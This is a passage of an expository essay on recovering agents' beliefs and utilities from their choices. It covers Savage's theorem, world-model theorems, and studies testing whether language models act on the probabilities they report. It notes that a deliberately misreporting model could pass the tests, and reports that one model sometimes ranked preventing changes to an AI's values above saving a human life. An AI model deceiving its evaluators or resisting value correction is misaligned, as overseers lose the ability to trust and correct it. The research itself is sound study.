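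Goals supply other things that Savage's theorem needs. We can attach any event E to turning left and any event F to turning right, so we can elicit the agent's comparison of any two events that concern the presses. More presses give finer events, much as the spinner did for the first cook. Outcomes tied to particular states cause no trouble either, because in a goal they are events that may or may not occur. "The cook makes a six-egg omelet" can be part of a goal, and we never have to assign it to a state where it is impossible.

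With cash bets, we had to assume that $20 has the same utility in every state. Here, the failure rate counts every success equally, but the agent may not value them equally. Suppose a robot knows that P = 0.5 but cares twice as much about succeeding when the doors open more than k times. It keeps turning right until k = 14, so we estimate P as 0.56. We made the same mistake with the husband who enjoys money less without his wife.

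We can detect this if we know the true probability. At k = 13 the robot bets on an event with probability 0.345 instead of one with probability 0.655, so its failure rate is at least 47 percent. Without the true probability, we can't distinguish this robot from one that thinks the doors open more often.

The method also cannot discover the agent's utility, because we stipulate it. Two robots with the same beliefs but opposite aims of their own would make the same turns, as long as both pursued the goals we gave them. The method has no counterpart to Savage's second stage, which measures how much the agent values each outcome.

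Inverse reinforcement learning might provide a reward function for the agent. Richens and colleagues point out that it infers a goal from a policy and a model of the environment, while their method infers the model from the policy and the goal. We could give the agent goals to find its model, then use that model to infer a reward from what the agent does without instructions. This would work only if the agent relied on the same beliefs in both settings, and many different rewards would still fit its behavior.

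### The true probabilities or the agent's own

Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with Savage's in two ways. First, theirs recovers the environment's true probabilities, because only an agent whose choices reflect those probabilities could succeed so often. Savage's theorem fits probabilities and utilities to an agent's preferences, but this doesn't show that the agent has learned anything about its environment. One might even fit them to a policy that acts at random. Second, their theorem doesn't require the agent to rank all acts, since a policy specifies only the agent's top choice.

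The difference on this last point is smaller than it seems, because each either-or goal makes the agent compare two events, and the method needs many such goals. The agent's choices therefore provide much of the ranking of events that Savage's first stage uses. They don't provide the ranking of acts with more than two consequences.

Richens and colleagues propose a variant that recovers what the agent believes, even when it may be wrong. They assume that the agent has a model M of its environment and that, according to M, its policy succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best policy. The same procedure then recovers M instead of the true probabilities, with the same bound on the error. This allows for an agent that plans imperfectly, which Savage's axioms do not. But it assumes that the agent has probabilities, which Savage derives.

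The proof also requires M to assign a fixed probability to each transition. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the button is worn, in which case the doors open with probability 0.2, and a 40 percent chance that it is fine, in which case they open with probability 0.8. Its probability that the next press opens the doors is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. But it thinks the doors will more likely than not open at most 7 times in 25 presses (the probability is about 0.53), so it turns left from k = 7 on and we estimate 0.28. With more presses the estimate would drift toward 0.2, so we could at least tell that something was wrong.

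When an agent performs badly, we can't tell from its policy whether its beliefs are wrong or its planning is poor. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent isn't competent at the goals it can reach, one can construct a different model of the environment under which the same policy looks competent. We therefore have to check that the agent succeeds in the real environment before treating the recovered model as accurate. Richens and colleagues add that their method may underestimate an agent that knows a great deal but plans badly.

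Even for a competent agent, the theorem proves only that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the probabilities. It doesn't show that the agent uses them to plan. *Math for AI safety* makes the same point about the earlier causal theorem, which does not show whether or how the agent represents the model internally.

### Random choices and hidden situations

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random. A robot that tosses a coin to decide which way to turn, and then does its best, succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, whatever the probabilities are. Its δ on these goals is therefore no more than 0.5, but an observer learns nothing about the probabilities from its turns. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that randomize, but the extension requires δ to be below 0.5 and gives a weaker guarantee. With P = 0.5, δ = 0 and a depth of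 51, the bound on the error rises from 0.1 to about 0.18.

The 2025 result holds even for agents that usually fail, but only if they don't randomize, a condition that *Math for AI safety* omits. This matters for language models, which often sample their answers. An experimenter would have to give the model the same goal many times to find out which first move it makes more often.

Cifuentes also proves that the theorem still holds when the agent can't see what situation it is in. The goals have no time limit, so after its first move the agent can wander at random and will eventually make all the required attempts, even though it could hardly learn its way around. It only needs to know which of the two events is more likely, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out.

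If we instead define the goals in terms of what the agent observes, its policy may reveal nothing about its beliefs. When every situation looks the same to the agent, for example, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the probabilities of moving between situations. To learn what an agent believes about a hidden condition, we therefore have to score it on the condition itself, not just on the signals it receives. Cifuentes adds that penalizing the agent for taking too long might invalidate the result.

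### Announcing changes to the environment

An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), keeps the goal fixed and changes the environment. The agent makes a single decision, and we know its utility. We tell the agent about a change to the environment, such as forcing a variable to a certain value with probability α, and observe how its policy responds. We infer its beliefs from the value of α at which it switches from one action to another.

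We can apply this to the agent from the hidden-condition example, which treats a patient when it thinks the condition is more likely than not. Suppose we cure each patient in advance with probability α, and tell the agent α but not which patients we cured. As α rises, the agent eventually stops treating patients with signal 1.

The point at which the agent stops depends on how likely it thinks the condition is and on what it thinks causes what. If the signal is a test result, curing a patient makes signal 1 less likely, so a patient who still gets signal 1 is less likely to be one of those we cured. If the signal is a gene that causes the condition, curing the patient doesn't change the signal.

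| Probability of the condition after signal 1, before any cures | Agent stops treating at this α if the signal is a test result | Agent stops treating at this α if the signal is a gene |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.167 |

The two agents in the rows ranked all four policies in the same order, but here they switch at different points. The columns also distinguish between agents that assign the same probabilities to every combination of signal and condition and disagree only about which causes which.

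Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, the optimal policies under every such change determine the complete causal structure and all the probabilities of the variables that influence utility. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes the spread of results but not their average, and so never affects the best decision. If the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible by at most a small amount, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to that amount, and we may miss some weak causal links.

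The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable, including those it can't observe. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence these variables, as when a doctor classifies patients by risk. Richens and Everitt expect that this second assumption could be dropped. Their proof relies on being able to query the agent's policy any number of times and get exact answers. *Math for AI safety* lists as an open problem how many experiments one would need if each revealed only a single sampled action.

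Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that an agent needs more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each situation is to follow from each action. It doesn't need to know which of two features of the next situation causes the other, but that knowledge may matter once someone changes one of them.

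### Predicting behavior in new situations

If we can't announce changes and observe how the agent responds, we have to predict its behavior from what it did in training. In the medical example from Bellot and colleagues, the training data did not determine which treatment the system would choose once a second drug gave good blood pressure to every patient who took it.

More relevant training data can settle the question. Among patients with naturally good blood pressure, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. Let q be the share of such patients in training. According to the system's beliefs, the advantage of treatment 1 after the change is then at least

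q + q/2 − 1.

This is the result if treatment 1 fails for all the other patients and treatment 0 works for all of them. With q = 2/5, as in the original example, the result is −0.4. If q is above 2/3, the result is positive, so we can be sure the system will choose treatment 1.

Bellot and colleagues also calculate, for q = 2/5, how much less we can infer under weaker assumptions. In the last two rows of the next table, a change we understand less well replaces the second drug. The fourth row is for patients with good blood pressure.

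| What we know or assume | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 | Highest possible advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs in training and a known utility | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Beliefs in training that may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| A utility that counts at least 90 percent of the patients who do well as successes | −0.64 | 0.82 |
| An unknown change, after which 90 percent of patients have good blood pressure | −0.55 | 1 |
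| An unknown change in what determines blood pressure | −1 | 1 |

The third row allows for a system that has learned to pursue something slightly different from what we measure. If we knew nothing about how its utility relates to our measure, the advantage could again be anywhere from −1 to 1. The last row is an instance of a general theorem that the system's past behavior can never rule out any decision if we know which variables will change but not how.

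Some of a system's beliefs can't be inferred from its behavior even when the environment stays the same. Bellot and colleagues consider whether a system thinks its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group. They prove that any behavior is consistent both with the system believing its decisions are perfectly fair and with it believing they are far from fair. The system's beliefs about harm are easier to bound. Its record shows how many patients do well under each treatment, which limits how many it can think would have done better under the other one.

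## Testing whether language models act on the probabilities they report

A language model can tell us how probable it thinks something is, but it may not act on that probability. If we could rely on its reports, we wouldn't need bets, proxies or either-or goals to find out what it believes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests of whether a model's choices fit the probabilities it reports. Neither test requires us to know the model's utilities.

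### Utility that depends on the action and the state

In these tests, a model reads evidence about a patient and chooses an action, such as diagnosing a disease. There are two states, since the patient either has the disease or doesn't. Utility may depend on both the action and the state, so diagnosing a sick patient and diagnosing a healthy one can be different outcomes, each possible in only one state. The tests therefore don't require constant acts.

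The agent doesn't have to maximize expected utility exactly. It chooses a probability q(a) for each action a so as to maximize

the sum of q(a) · (expected utility of a) − C(q),

where C is a strictly convex function of all the choice probabilities together. One version of C gives the standard model of noisy choice from inverse reinforcement learning. Another penalizes departures from a default policy, as developers often do when they fine-tune language models.

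Utility must not also depend on the evidence. If it did, any behavior would maximize expected utility for some utility function, namely one that rewards whatever the model does given that evidence, and the model wouldn't need beliefs about the disease.

This restriction can misclassify agents. Suppose a doctor reports a 0.2 probability of disease for both older and younger patients, but treats only the older ones because the disease would harm them more. Unknown to her, 30 percent of the older patients and 10 percent of the younger ones have it. Her choices then help us predict who is sick, even though she reported her beliefs accurately. Her choices alone cannot distinguish her from a doctor who secretly thinks the older patients are more likely to be sick. Yamin and colleagues choose to count any such difference as part of the agent's belief.

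### The two tests

The first test asks whether the action helps to predict the truth once we know the reported probability. For an agent of the kind just described, it shouldn't:

P(sick given the report and the action) = P(sick given the report).

The evidence affects such an agent's choice only through the agent's belief. If the agent has the same belief about two patients, it chooses each action with the same probability for both, and any difference in what it does is due to chance. So if the action helps predict a patient's condition even when the report is known, something about the patient affected the choice and is missing from the report.

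A model that reports random numbers and acts at random would pass this test. The second test therefore requires choices to shift consistently as the reported probability rises. Let d(a) be the utility of action a if the patient is sick minus its utility if the patient is healthy. For a reported probability p, take the average of d(a) over the actions, weighted by how often the model chooses each one:

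m(p) = the sum of q(a given p) · d(a).

As p rises, m(p) must never fall, and it must rise whenever the choice probabilities change. We don't know d(a), so Yamin and colleagues search for values of it that satisfy this condition. A model that can only treat or wait passes if the share of patients it treats never reverses direction as p rises.

Yamin and colleagues prove that reports and actions pass both tests if and only if some agent of this kind could have produced them while believing exactly what it reported. So without further assumptions about utility, no other test of the same data could reject a model that passes these two. The proof requires C to be convex, but not strictly convex.

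### Results on four medical tasks

The four tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants. The cases for the first two tasks came from real patient data, and those for the other two came from probability models built by an expert in pediatric medicine.

The study tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning. These models came out in January, April and August 2025, so they are now well behind the best. Each task had 200 cases, each repeated five times. The models reported a probability in one conversation and chose in another whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

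All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, as judged by how strongly the action and the true diagnosis depend on each other once the report is known. To find out how much this matters, Yamin and colleagues trained a statistical method to predict the diagnosis from the report alone, and then from the report and the action. They tested both sets of predictions on new patients.

| Model | Average reduction in squared error from adding the action (95% interval) | Second test: strictly consistent | Weakly consistent | Inconsistent |
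|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 2 tasks | 2 tasks | 0 tasks |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The averages don't show how much the results varied between tasks. Adding the action reduced the error by about 30 percent for Llama 4 Scout on the diabetes task, but increased it by 3.5 percent for DeepSeek R1 on the crying infants task. The reduction was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations. So the reports always left out some information, but often too little for adding the action to improve a prediction.

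On the second test, 9 combinations were strictly consistent and 6 were only weakly consistent, meaning the data didn't rule out a margin of zero. Llama 4 Scout on fever was neither. The two tests can also give very different results for the same model. On crying infants, Llama 4 Scout had the worst result of all on the first test and the best on the second.

Random variation in the reports could explain some of the failures on the first test. Suppose half of a model's patients have a 20 percent chance of being sick and the other half have a 60 percent chance. The model has a single accurate belief about each patient, and it treats only the second half. It reports its exact belief half the time and 40 percent otherwise. Among the patients with a report of 40 percent, those it treats have a 60 percent chance of being sick and those it doesn't treat have a 20 percent chance. The model therefore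 fails the test, even though it acts on its beliefs. In the experiment, repeated reports about the same case had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so this variation was not negligible.

### The tests check order but not size

With two states, replacing each reported probability with another number makes no difference to either test, as long as higher reports stay higher. The first test compares patients who have the same report, and those patients still share a report after the change. The second depends only on the order of the reports. In practice, Yamin and colleagues sort the reports into five groups of equal size, and each patient stays in the same group.

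By their theorem, if a model passes with its original reports, there is also an agent that believes the altered numbers and behaves in exactly the same way. For example, suppose that waiting has utility 0 and that treating gains 8 if the patient is sick and loses 2 otherwise. Treating is then worthwhile if

8p − 2(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.2.

A second agent gains only 2 from treating a sick patient and loses 2 from treating a healthy one, so it treats when the probability of sickness is above 0.5. Multiplying the first agent's odds by four turns a probability of 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) into 0.5 (even odds).

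| First agent's belief | Value of treating (gain 8, loss 2) | Second agent's belief | Value of treating (gain 2, loss 2) | Choice of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.5 | 0.17 | −1.3 | Wait |
| 0.10 | −1.0 | 0.31 | −0.8 | Wait |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 1.2 | Treat |
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 0.94 | 1.8 | Treat |

The two agents make the same choice for every patient. Even if they choose partly at random, a suitable C for each makes their choice probabilities equal, because the two columns of values are in the same order. A model that has the first agent's beliefs but reports the second agent's passes both tests, and every additive representation allows this kind of mismatch.

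The tests also can't tell whether a model is reporting the probability that the patient is sick or the probability that the patient is healthy. A model that was asked for the first and always reported the second would still pass, because the second test allows utilities on which it is better to treat healthy patients than sick ones. We would reject those utilities as absurd for a doctor, but doing so requires an extra assumption about the model's preferences.

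As a robustness check, Yamin and colleagues corrected the reports to match the true frequencies more closely and repeated the first test. All 16 combinations still failed, and the measured dependence rose in 15 of them. This illustrates the point about order, since a correction that kept all the reports distinct could not have removed a real dependence. Isotonic regression, the method they used, can give different reports the same value, which discards information.

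Another check does depend on the size of the probabilities, but it compares reports only with each other. Suppose that half of all patients smoke, and a model reports a probability of 0.3 for smokers and 0.1 for nonsmokers. It should report 0.2 for a patient who may or may not smoke. If we multiply the odds by four, the reports become 0.63 for smokers, 0.31 for nonsmokers and 0.50 for the patient who may or may not smoke, but the average of the first two is 0.47. To be consistent again, the model would have to report that 59 percent of patients smoke. The models in the study typically made much larger errors on checks like this than a statistical method trained on the true probabilities. Doing well on the tests with actions didn't guarantee doing well on these checks.

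Yamin and colleagues also told the models that their reports would be graded with a quadratic scoring rule. In Savage's theory, the probability of an event doesn't depend on the prize for betting on it, so the scoring rule shouldn't change the reports. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the changes were about as large as the variation between repeated reports. For Llama 4 Scout, they were more than twice as large as that variation (0.22 against 0.10).

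Passing every check wouldn't prove that a model is honest because, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge, a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass. To learn from a model's choices how strongly it believes something, we need to know more about its utilities or use something like the proxy method, which compares prizes only within a single state.

### Telling the model the payoffs

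*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) specifies the payoffs. Wilder also worked on the earlier study, so this is not an independent replication. The paper covers nine models, up to GPT-5.6 Terra, and three tasks: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, identifying werewolves in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each task, each model answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases. Three of the questions asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision.

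Twelve of the decision questions came in matched sets of three. One set, for example, consisted of the following:

- Screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 20 percent.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen the patient, if missing a case is four times as costly as screening a healthy person.

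In all three, an agent that follows the stated payoffs should switch at a probability of 0.2. A model that multiplied the odds by four in its reports would accept the bet only when it reported at least 0.5, so we could detect the distortion.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the reported probability at which each model switched its choice. Of the three models they illustrate, GPT-5.6 Terra switched closer to the stated thresholds than Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B did. The weaker models also responded differently to the three versions of a question and often required a higher probability before accepting a bet. They note that risk aversion could explain this. For the strongest models, the reported probabilities agree with choices in magnitude as well as in ranking.

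This conclusion holds only if the models adopted the stated payoffs and no others. A model that places extra value on screening because it benefits patients might screen even when its probability of disease is below the threshold, and we would wrongly infer that its probability was higher. The models also wrote out their reasoning before they answered, so a model could have written down a probability and compared it with the threshold. The number would then have guided its choice, but it might not do so when nobody mentions a threshold or asks for the model's reasoning.

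Smolin and Wilder also allow for random variation in the reports. They treat each answer as a noisy sign of one underlying belief about the case, infer that belief from some of the answers, and use it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions ordered 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly. A single reported probability accounted for more than 90 percent of the best models' predictable behavior, measured by how far the predictions beat chance.

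They also repeated a version of the first test. After accounting for the inferred belief, the decisions of highly capable models added little information about the truth, less than 5 percent on a scale relative to how common the condition was. But they inferred the belief partly from the decisions themselves, which makes this version easier to pass. The percentage is also on a different scale from the reductions in error in the earlier study, so we can't compare them to tell how much models have improved.

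A further experiment with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 suggests why reports vary. Smolin and Wilder had each model reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model can therefore reach a somewhat different belief in each conversation, and the probability it reports in one may not match the belief behind its choice in another. Reports usually predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning.

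### Utilities for described outcomes

Other researchers have measured models' utilities without trying to derive their beliefs. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

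Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model chooses the better outcome 84 percent of the time.

The method treats outcomes as state-free, meaning that each has the same utility whatever else is true. It doesn't require the model to rank impossible acts, because the model compares only descriptions. But a short description leaves out most of the circumstances, and the model has to fill them in. The utility of "a six-egg omelet" would then be an average over the situations in which the model expects to find one.

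This makes the fitted utilities resemble Jeffrey's desirabilities more than Savage's utilities. Mazeika and colleagues provide some evidence for this reading. They find that the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election is roughly the average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning, and that such averages fit larger models better. The same holds for gambles with stated odds, such as an even chance of $100. A fitted utility can therefore change because the model's probabilities changed, even if its values did not.

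In the largest models Mazeika and colleagues tested, preferences were cyclic in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes. These models also chose the option with the highest fitted utility on more than 60 percent of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The most widely discussed result was a set of exchange rates implying that GPT-4o would give up about ten lives in the United States to save one in Japan.

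### How stable the fitted utilities are

The exchange rates depend on forcing the model to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested GPT-4o on the same countries with two rating scales. The model favored some countries over others when the scale had no neutral midpoint, but answered "no preference" for every pair when it had one. The neutral answers could be a trained response that hides a real preference, since Mazeika and colleagues had already observed that a model may deny such preferences if asked directly. The forced answers could equally be arbitrary tie-breaks.

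A neutral answer can also mean either indifference or a preferential gap. When the 24 models in *Mind the Gap* (2026) could answer "no preference" or "depends", between 48 and 100 percent of each model's answers about stated preferences were neutral. Some models mostly chose "depends", which we would expect from an agent whose utility varies with the state if the question doesn't specify the state.

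Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models compare 50 outcomes either with no further context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

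The exchange rates were less stable than the order. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of the most extreme changes may be artifacts. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and then divide one utility by another, so a small change in a utility near zero can greatly alter the ratio. But even the rate between money and human lives typically varied by a factor of almost two. If we count the writing task as part of the state, these are state-dependent utilities. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user expected.

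Models also choose inconsistently when the outcomes themselves change slightly. Ajayi and colleagues counted a sequence as consistent if the model never chose a better version of an outcome less often than a worse one. On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 percent of sequences were consistent. When the same models compared two versions directly, they identified the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average, so the failures appeared mainly when they compared the versions with other outcomes. Models that reasoned first were consistent in 89 percent of sequences about lives and species, but in only 39 percent of those about personal freedom. Consistency did not increase steadily with model size, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had found with their own measures.

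The fitted utilities may also have little influence on what a model does outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, they compared an entry written for an outcome the model ranked high with one written for an outcome it ranked low.

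| What differed between the two entries | How often judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer in the instructions | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no sponsor | 40.5% |

The judges were also language models and didn't know what the sponsor had promised. The first result is close to chance, although the second shows the models could have written better entries. The models did respond to the stated consequences, since they wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful.

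Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model. But an outcome gives an agent reason to work harder only if the agent believes better work makes that outcome more likely. The models may have doubted that the sponsor existed or that a better essay would win, and the experiment didn't measure those beliefs.
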